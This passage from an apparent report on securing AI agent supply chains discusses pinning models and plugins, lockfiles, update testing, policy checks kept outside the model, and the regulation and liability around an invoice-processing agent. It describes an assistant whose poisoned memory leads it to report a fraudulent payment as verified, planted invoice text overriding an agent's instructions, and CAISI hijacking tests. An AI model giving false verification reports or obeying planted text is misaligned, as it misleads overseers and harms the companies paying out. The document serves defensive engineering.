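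AIR argues that no marketplace can fully solve the problem, because the mistake happens inside the agent. A marketplace can limit the problem by accepting only plugins from hosts that reject misleading branch names, which in practice means GitHub. This doesn't help with Gemini CLI's version of the flaw, but for Copilot users without a fix, installing only plugins hosted on GitHub and turning off automatic updates are sensible precautions.

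### Checking at the moment of use

Plugin4Shell shows that pinning requires checking the component that arrives, as well as the one the agent requested. The check should run again each time the agent loads the component, because someone can change the files after installation. In Copilot, for example, a plugin from a marketplace stored in a local folder loads directly from that folder, so an edit to its files takes effect in the next session without an update.

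The *agent-supply-chain* skill on skills.sh provides a simple version of this check. According to its description, it computes a digest for every file in a plugin, saves the list, and later compares the files with it. A skill consists of instructions, so the check works only if the agent's model carries them out. It is safer to build the check into the program that loads plugins, as SIGIL does, and to keep the list where neither the agent nor the plugin's author can edit it.

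Computing the digest of a 5-gigabyte model file takes ten seconds at 500 megabytes a second, and the invoice company's server needs to do it only when it loads the model. The server should then load the same copy that it checked. If it reads the file again from a shared disk, an attacker could have swapped the file after the check.

### When a pinned model disappears

A company can use a hosted model only as long as the provider serves it, while a model file saved on the company's own disk will still be there next year.

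Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. On 23 November 2026, it told customers that Claude Opus 4.5 would retire exactly 60 days later, on 22 January 2027. The dated and undated names stop working at the same time, so using the dated one doesn't give customers extra time. Opus 4.5 was the hardest model to hijack in the competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, and a company that chose it for that reason now has to find and test a replacement.

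Anthropic also publishes tentative earliest retirement dates for its current models, some as late as September 2027. It retires old models to free capacity for new ones, and acknowledges that this forces users to switch models and cuts researchers off from models they were studying. It has committed to preserving the weights long term and hopes to offer old models again someday, but neither helps an agent that stops working in January because its model was retired.

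DigitalOcean, a cloud company that hosts other developers' models, gives less warning. It emails customers 14 days before retirement, removes the model from its control panel a week later, and then returns an error to every request for it. It may adjust these periods for models from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI to match those companies' schedules.

Automated tests can finish within either notice period. The 3,000 tests for a model whose output can change a payment take about 100 hours if run one at a time, at the earlier estimate of two minutes each. A trial on real work would take too long. The invoice company handles ten disputed bills a week, so it would see about 86 in 60 days and 20 in 14 days, far short of the 300 it needs. It therefore has to start testing a replacement long before the notice arrives.

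Companies also have to know which of their agents use the model. Make's *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* warned users of the office automation service that any workflow set to use Claude Sonnet 4 or Opus 4 would fail after that date. Anthropic's customers can download a record of their usage by model and access key, which helps them find forgotten settings.

A government can remove a model without notice. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Anthropic restored them on 1 July. An agent pinned to one of these models, with no substitute, would have been without it for 19 days, or 456 hours. The supplier in the earlier outage example, which was unavailable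 1% of the time, was down for about 88 hours in a year.

The retirement policy did not help here because it covers only the provider's own decisions. A second model from the same provider might not have helped either if the order had been broader. A model from another provider would have been safer, and an open-weight model on the company's own disk would have been safer still, because nobody can switch it off remotely.

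### Fixes that arrive late

A more serious objection to pinning is that it keeps old flaws in place. Someone who had pinned Claude Code itself to a version from early June would still have had the flaw that made plugin pins unreliable. A company that pinned LiteLLM to a release before 1.97.0 may still be running a gateway with known vulnerabilities. Similarly, a company that pinned its model to Gemini 2.5 Pro would have missed the better resistance to hijacking in later Gemini models.

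Pinning does prevent some attacks. For example, pinned components kept the malicious versions out of LiteLLM's official container image. Users who had pinned Mir2k's models to the original commit would also have kept the clean templates when the account replaced them, although the trojan was in the files from the start.

Waiting a few days before adopting each new version is a reasonable compromise. The malicious LiteLLM releases were online for less than three hours, so a three-day wait would have avoided them. The same wait would also delay real fixes by three days. Waiting works only if someone else examines the new version in the meantime, and it doesn't protect against an update that stays harmless for weeks.

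Urgent fixes need a shorter wait, but they should go through the same tests. Attackers can call a malicious update a security fix too.

### A lockfile for the invoice agent

Pinning doesn't have to mean using one model. A company can approve several exact versions and let a router choose among them. Ordinary software records such decisions in a lockfile, a list of exact versions that the installer must follow. For the invoice agent, it might look like this, with invented names and shortened digests:

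```yaml
models:
  routine-work:
    allowed:
      - examplelab-small-20260710
      - otherlab-mini-20260802
    temperature: 0
  bank-details:
    file: 9f2c…41ab
    chat-template: 77d0…c3e8
    software: example-engine 4.2.1
    temperature: 0
    if-different: stop
  disputed-bills:
    allowed:
      - examplelab-large-20260901
      - otherlab-pro-20260815
    tools: none
    if-neither-answers: ask a person
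plugins:
  read-invoice-pdf:
    commit: 3b1e…90fd
    files: c84a…127e
    tested-with: [examplelab-small-20260710, otherlab-mini-20260802]
  accounting:
    code: on the vendor's server, cannot be pinned
    tool-descriptions: e05d…6b3c
    payment-limit: 5000 EUR
```

"Temperature" controls randomness. The router can still pick either of two models for a disputed bill, but with the word "auto" removed, it can no longer pick most of the models in the gateway's pool.

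Some entries give more protection than others. The server can recompute the digests for the local model and the document skill every time it loads them. For the hosted models, the agent can only compare the name in each reply with the list. For the accounting plugin, the agent can detect a change in the tool descriptions that the vendor's server sends, but not in the code behind them, which is why there is a payment limit.

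Each substitute on the list should pass the same tests as the first choice. Otherwise, an attacker who causes an outage, or a provider's safety check that wrongly flags an invoice, can switch the work to a less tested model. Where a provider offers automatic fallback, the company should choose the substitutes itself. Sending the substitute some ordinary work, perhaps one disputed bill a week, also helps the company discover a retired model or an expired key before it needs the substitute.

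The lockfile is a target, because anyone who can edit it can approve anything. Some coding agents now support parts of this arrangement. GitHub's release notes, *github/copilot-cli v1.0.70-0*, announce commit pins for plugins and a way for a trusted repository to fix the model and its reasoning effort. Storing these choices in the repository lets colleagues review changes to them like any other change, but it also lets anyone who can change the repository change the model. Copilot gives an organisation's plugin policy priority over a user's local settings, and it ignores repository settings that turn on automatic plugin updates.

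### Testing an update before adopting it

A pinned version must eventually be replaced, and *Test Before You Deploy* proposes a procedure for deciding when to accept a new one. The company first writes measurable requirements for the model, which Chishti and colleagues call production contracts. It then groups its tests by the kind of damage a failure would cause, runs each test several times, and scores each group separately. A compatibility gate compares the scores with the contracts and blocks the update for review if any group falls short. In the paper's example of a programming assistant, code that uses a database must pass more than 95% of its tests, structured output must always be in the right format, and security tests must find no violations.

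Separate scores matter because an average can hide a dangerous loss. Suppose the invoice company has 900 tests on routine bills and 100 on bank details. The old model passes 95% of the routine tests and 99% of the bank-detail tests, while the new one passes 98% and 90%. The overall score rises from 95.4% to 97.2%, even though the new model fails ten times as many bank-detail tests.

Chishti and colleagues tested the idea with 25 prompts and seven Claude models, running each prompt three to five times. Code for databases and logins stayed fairly stable across models, but structured output often changed. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 failed some item-processing tasks, Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript instead of Python, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra information. Any of these differences could break a program that expects a fixed format, even if a person would find the answer acceptable.

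Chishti and colleagues also report that a database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next, and suggest that Anthropic had changed something behind the scenes. Chance is at least as good an explanation. If a model gets a task right 80% of the time, there is a 24% chance that it passes all four runs on one day and fails at least one of four on the next. They also saw identical prompts pass in one run and fail in another. They worked by hand through Claude's web interface, which doesn't show the exact version. Their trial therefore shows that such tests can find differences, but not how often updates cause trouble.

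They acknowledge that they chose their thresholds by intuition and have no method for knowing whether a set of prompts covers enough of what a model will face. Five runs of a few prompts also can't support the thresholds in their example, because showing with 95% confidence that a model passes more than 95% of the time requires about 59 consecutive passes.

A test gate also works only when the company controls when a change takes effect. The company can test a new dated model version or plugin commit before adopting it. But if a provider changes a model under the same name, the new behaviour is in use before any test runs. Repeating the tests every night can help the company detect such a change sooner, but can't prevent it.

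After a new version has passed the gate, the company can introduce it in stages, starting with a small share of the work. This catches frequent failures better than rare ones. If the company handles 1,000 invoices a month and sends 5% of them to a new model that fails on 1% of invoices, it has only about a 40% chance of seeing a failure in the first month. The old version should stay in the lockfile during this time so that the company can go back to it. This is possible with a downloaded model for as long as the company keeps the file, and with Opus 4.5 until 22 January.

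## Managing a changing set of models and plugins

A lockfile is only useful if someone keeps it current and the agent's software follows it. The company has to decide who may add a component, who may stop one in an emergency, and what the agent does when it selects a component that isn't in the lockfile.

### One skill from request to removal

The invoice agent's document-reading skill goes through six stages, and the company needs a named person and a record at each.

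| Stage | Who decides | What the company records |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The head of the invoice team | What the skill is for, where it comes from, which permissions it needs |
| Admission | A security reviewer who didn't request it | Commit, digests, signer if there is one, test results, models tested with it, expiry date |
| Use | A policy check in the agent's software | Version loaded, model, invoice, decision |
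| Update | The security reviewer | What changed, and the new test results |
| Revocation | Any engineer on call, acting alone | Time, reason, which sessions stopped |
| Removal | The server's administrator | Where copies and keys were, and who confirmed that they are gone |

A reviewer checks a skill's provenance to learn whose it is and vets it to see how it behaves in tests. Pinning the skill ensures that both findings still apply to the copy the agent loads.

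An agent may suggest a component but shouldn't be able to approve it. Yang and colleagues describe how agents sometimes invent plausible names for packages that don't exist. The same invented names recur across models, so an attacker can register them in advance. Anyone reviewing an agent's request should first check who published the component and when.

Revoking a skill needs fewer people than admitting one because a mistaken revocation does less harm. If the company wrongly stops the skill, staff type in figures from PDFs for a few hours, whereas wrongly admitting it can expose the company's passwords. Restoring a revoked skill should require the reviewer again.

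Expiry dates keep the list of approved components from growing indefinitely. Suppose the company admits two components a month, each approval lasts six months, and reviewers renew half of the approvals that expire. Components then stay on the list for a year on average, and the list levels off at about 24. Without expiry dates, it would reach 72 after three years unless someone removed some.

### A policy check outside the model

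Instructions in a prompt can't enforce the list reliably, because text planted in an invoice may override them. The check has to be ordinary software that the model can't skip or edit. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes an agent runtime, the program that runs an agent and its tools, built on this principle. The model only proposes actions, and the host application decides which ones to carry out and logs what happened.

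For the invoice agent, the check could work like this:

1. A router or the agent's model proposes a model or plugin for the next step.
2. The check looks for it in the lockfile and compares digests or, for a hosted model, names, once before sending the request and again when the reply arrives.
3. It confirms that the lockfile allows this component for this task and, for a skill, with this model.
4. It works out what the step may do, given everything that has influenced it so far.
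5. It allows the step, refuses it or asks a person, and records the decision where the agent can't change it.

The check should refuse when it can't be completed, for example because a reply doesn't name a model or the server with the list is down. Engineers call this failing closed. If 1,000 invoices a month each need seven checks and the software wrongly refuses 0.1% of the checks, about seven invoices a month go to a person. A list server that is down 0.1% of the time stops the agent for about nine hours a year, which hardly matters for bills due in 30 days. A hospital or a payment network might need a local copy of the list that stays valid for a short time.

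Refusing a skill also has to end the step. Otherwise, an agent with command-line access could fetch the skill's text from the web and follow it without loading it as a skill.

Agentao is a design with public code, but Jin and colleagues don't formally guarantee that it is safe. The measured results from 2026 come from narrower systems. SIGIL's loader rejected every altered skill, and ROPE's tighten-only rule held against attacks that did not adapt to it. At SIGIL's speed, seven checks would add about a second to each invoice. Exact comparison is fast and dependable, but it can't catch an approved component that misuses its permissions.

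### The least trusted component sets the limit

A step should have only the permissions that the company would give to the least trusted component that has influenced it. Because permissions don't always form a single ranking, a precise version uses sets. If *I*(*s*) is everything that has influenced step *s*, and *P*(*c*) is the set of actions the company would allow on the word of *c* alone, then

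*P*(*s*) = the actions that appear in *P*(*c*) for every *c* in *I*(*s*)

Documents, models and plugins can all influence an answer indirectly. If a cheap model summarizes a web page and a frontier model reads the summary, the page has influenced the frontier model's answer. Switching to a better model therefore doesn't restore any permissions the agent has lost.

The invoice agent would be almost useless if the company applied the rule strictly. Every payment depends on an invoice written by an outsider, and the company wouldn't let an outsider schedule payments, so a person would have to approve all 1,000 invoices each month. At three minutes each, that is 50 hours of work.

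The company can recover most of this time by taking payment details from its own records instead of the invoice. The payment step takes the account number from the supplier's record and the maximum amount from the purchase order, and fixed software compares both with the invoice. The invoice can still influence whether the company pays, but it can't change who gets paid or raise the payment above the order amount. If a person still has to handle 43 disputed bills and 20 account changes each month, the work falls to about three hours. The company also has to keep its supplier records accurate and protect them from the agent.

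Approval only works if the approver sees the original facts. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) describes a finance assistant with a false entry in its memory. Influenced by that entry, the assistant reports that it has verified the policy requirements and the supplier payment is therefore safe. The finance operator trusts the report and approves the payment, which is fraudulent. A better approval screen would show the purchase order, the account on record and the account on the invoice, without the agent's opinion.

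The example also shows that an outsider's text can influence an agent after the task ends. Many agents save notes for later sessions, and Yang and colleagues cite an attack that planted false records in an agent's memory using only ordinary queries, and succeeded 76.8% of the time on average. The software should therefore save each note's source with it, so that it still treats a note based on an invoice as an outsider's text a month later.

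### Bank details, an outage and a malicious skill

Only the local model may read the page with the bank details, and only if the model's file matches the approved digest. If the server running the model fails, the page goes unread until the server is working again. Sending the page to a hosted model would avoid the delay but reveal the details to another company, so the lockfile lists no substitute.

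If the first frontier model is unavailable for a disputed bill, the check allows the second one on the list, which has passed the same tests. If neither is available, the bill goes to a person rather than the cheap model. With ten disputed bills a week, an outage of both models as long as the 19-day withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June would leave about 27 bills for staff. The agent could still handle routine bills during that time.

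Now suppose that at 10:00 one morning a security company reports that the approved version of the document-reading skill steals credentials. The invoice company might set itself these deadlines:

| Deadline | Action |
|---|---|
| 10:05 | The engineer on call revokes the skill and stops every session that has loaded it |
| 10:15 | The finance team suspends payments that the agent has scheduled |
| 11:00 | Administrators replace the gateway key, the accounting plugin's login and any other credentials the skill could reach |
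| End of the day | Staff use the run records to list every invoice the skill has handled, and begin checking the payments |
| End of the week | Administrators rebuild the server, delete remaining copies and check the agent's memory and settings |

Stopping the sessions matters because a skill's instructions stay in the text the model reads, so blocking new loads wouldn't affect an agent that had already read them. The administrators should replace the credentials from another machine, since the skill could also steal new ones entered on the affected machine.

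How often the agent's software checks for revocations determines how many invoices the malicious skill handles after it is revoked. At 1,000 invoices a month, the agent processes about 48 each working day, or six an hour. Up to 48 more invoices could go through the skill if the software checks once a day, but probably no more than one if it checks every five minutes. Because the skill can steal a password in a single run, the company has to replace the credentials even if the engineer revokes the skill within seconds.

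If reviewers admitted the skill six weeks earlier, it has handled about 1,400 invoices. Its script opened whole PDFs before the agent sent any page to the local model, so the company should assume that the suppliers' bank details have leaked. Keeping those details away from hosted models didn't protect them from a plugin on the same machine.

Going back to the skill's previous version is safe only if someone has established when the harmful instructions first appeared and that the author controlled their account before then. Until both are established, the company should also suspend the author's other plugins.

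### What guidance and law ask for

In December 2025, OWASP listed the agentic supply chain (ASI04) among the ten main risks for agents. The category covers tools, prompts, models and connections to other agents that an agent loads while running and that may be poisoned or impersonated. Sotiropoulos, who co-leads the list, recommends signed manifests, bills of materials for AI, pinned versions and sandboxes for third-party tool servers. He also advises companies to limit how far a failure can spread and not to treat a review as final. The advice covers provenance, pinning and containment well, but it is voluntary, and companies still have to decide how much testing is enough.

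NIST's guidance is also voluntary. Its most useful work for this purpose is CAISI's research on agent hijacking, which NIST calls a key area of focus. A reviewer can use the published results to decide which models the company should run its own tests on.

The EU's AI Act is binding, but its strictest duties apply to uses it classes as high-risk, which include screening job applicants but not processing supplier invoices. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. When they take effect, companies using such systems will have to keep the logs they control for at least six months.

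Under the Act, a change that the original assessment didn't plan for can count as a "substantial modification" and require a new assessment if it affects whether the system complies. A developer who had assessed an agent with two named models could probably switch between them without a new assessment. It is harder to see how anyone could assess an agent whose router chooses from a pool of models that grows without notice.

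The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers software and connected devices sold in the EU. Since September 2026, manufacturers have had to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. From December 2027, they must also check the third-party components they build in and keep a bill of materials that covers at least the product's top-level dependencies. A list that covered only those would leave out most of the 1,754 packages behind the web-design skill that Jia and colleagues examined.

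This law covers a vendor that sells an installable accounting plugin, but generally not the invoice company, which built its agent for its own use. It also may not cover a service that runs entirely on a vendor's server, even though customers are least able to inspect that kind of service.

### Country of origin or tested behaviour

A company also has to decide whether to rule out some models whatever their test results. In the United States, this debate is mostly about Chinese open-weight models. The chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and China Select Committee (2026) published a report on them in November, after a seven-month investigation of their use at Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which develops the coding tool Cursor. The report makes 12 recommendations, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House* (Smalley, 2026). They include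 a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and in sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, a bill of materials for AI, and systematic evaluation of Chinese models.

The chairmen's best argument is that models can differ in behaviour and security in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. They are right, since no practical number of clean tests can rule out a backdoor with a rare trigger, but this applies to models from every country. The argument supports singling out Chinese models only if their developers are more likely to add a backdoor, for example because their government could order them to.

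The chairmen also raise concerns about dependence. They point out that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. They compare the situation to that of Huawei and ZTE network equipment, which Congress funded a $5 billion program to replace. A company that already has a model's file can keep running it, though it might not get the next version. The chairmen say that replacing a model can take months. A company with a tested substitute in its lockfile should need much less time.

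The evidence on behaviour doesn't support treating all Chinese models alike. The DeepSeek models that CAISI tested in 2025 were far easier to hijack than US frontier models, but CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports no successful hijackings of that newer Chinese model. CAISI tried 31 publicly available attacks, hidden in emails, calendar events and documents, and used the most effective one for each situation.

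CAISI then used an automated system that kept searching for better attacks. GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed US ones. This test covered only one attack goal and one delivery method. The US models also had their providers' extra safeguards switched on, which may explain part of the gap.

CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers from downloaded weights, and warns that hosted versions may give different results. The test is therefore better evidence about a copy on the invoice company's own server than about the same model reached through a gateway.

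Tests can also give different results. The security company F5 publishes an index of resistance to prompt injection and jailbreaks, on which higher scores are better. In July 2026, GLM-5.2 scored 46.58, compared with 81.13 for a Qwen model and 93.08 for Claude Sonnet 5. F5 concludes that a model's provider is not a reliable guide to its resistance. The index measures something broader than agent hijacking, so it doesn't contradict CAISI's result. But a company that excludes models based on their behaviour has to choose a test that resembles its own agent's work.

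Excluding models by origin is also difficult in practice, because origin is hard to establish. In *Two Loops*, Luong (2026) counted more than 100,000 models on Hugging Face derived from Alibaba's Qwen. Cisco found, as Townsend (2026) reports in *Think You've Eliminated Chinese AI?*, that country labels can hide which models a product builds on and what it inherits from them. An American company's fine-tuned model may therefore have a Chinese parent that its buyers don't know about. The chairmen likewise warn that companies can adapt, rename and pass on a model without disclosing its origin. A ban would need the bill of materials they propose, and many of its entries would rest on publishers' unchecked claims.

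Supporters of open weights emphasise cost and control. The chairmen acknowledged these attractions in a July letter, quoted in the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026). Airbnb, for example, runs customised Qwen models on US-based infrastructure, and one of them helps with about 80,000 customer interactions a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Airbnb therefore doesn't have to send those conversations to Alibaba.

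More than 270 companies and organisations, including DoorDash, have signed the open letter in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). It opposes premature restrictions on open models and argues that protections should address demonstrated harms. It also concedes that modified versions of a released model are hard to trace. Many signatories sell or use open models, so they have a commercial interest in the outcome. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, made a similar appeal to lawmakers in December (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

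Private companies could still legally use Chinese models in July 2026, according to CDO Magazine, though several US agencies had restricted some Chinese AI services. A company not bound by a legal or contractual ban can exclude models for different reasons depending on the task. Excluding a model because of its origin is reasonable where a hidden trigger could do serious damage and nothing would catch it, as in software that controls a power grid. Origin matters much less for the invoice agent's local model, which has no tools and whose account numbers the company checks against its own records. For that task, a Chinese model that resists hijacking would be a better choice than an American one that doesn't.

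Agentao raises the same question because its developers, Jin, Jiao and Tong, all work at institutions of China's public security system. A company that excludes software by origin would reject their runtime, while one that judges software by inspection could read the code, which is much more informative than reading a model's weights.

### Who is responsible for what

Several organisations can contribute to one wrong payment, and each controls something the others can't.

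| Party | What it controls | What it should answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Model hub | Account names, hosting, takedowns | Letting strangers take over names, leaving known malware online |
| Gateway | Traffic, provider keys, model labels | Altered replies, leaked keys, false model names |
| Plugin author | Code, instructions, updates | Harmful changes, undeclared dependencies, a poorly protected account |
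| Company running the agent | Choice of components, permissions, payment checks | Giving a component more authority than it needed |

Suppose an attacker takes over a skill author's account and publishes an update that changes account numbers. The invoice agent installs it and pays €4,180 to the attacker. The author failed to protect the account, and the hub distributed the update. But the company let the agent install an unreviewed version and didn't compare the account number with the supplier's record. Only the company could have known that this skill would influence payments, so it is reasonable for the company to bear the loss first and then try to recover some of it from the others.

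The company shouldn't be responsible for everything, though. A hub can stop the reuse of deleted names for all its users at once, while thousands of companies would each have to guard against it. Some flaws are also beyond the company's control. Plugin4Shell was a mistake in the agent software, so the software's vendors are responsible for it.

Run records let the company apply these distinctions. If it saved the account number at each step, it can show whether the skill, the local model or the accounting plugin changed the number. Each supplier can plausibly blame another if the company saved only the final payment.

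A contract can settle much of this in advance. The company can ask its gateway to name the model behind every reply and to report a security breach within 24 hours. It can ask the accounting vendor for notice before changes to its tools and for compensation if the vendor's own code causes a false payment. For high-risk systems, the AI Act will require a written agreement on the information and technical access that suppliers provide, but the Act exempts most free and open-source components. The author of a free skill may be a volunteer with no contract and no money to pay for damage. A company that admits such a skill should assume it will bear any loss the skill causes.
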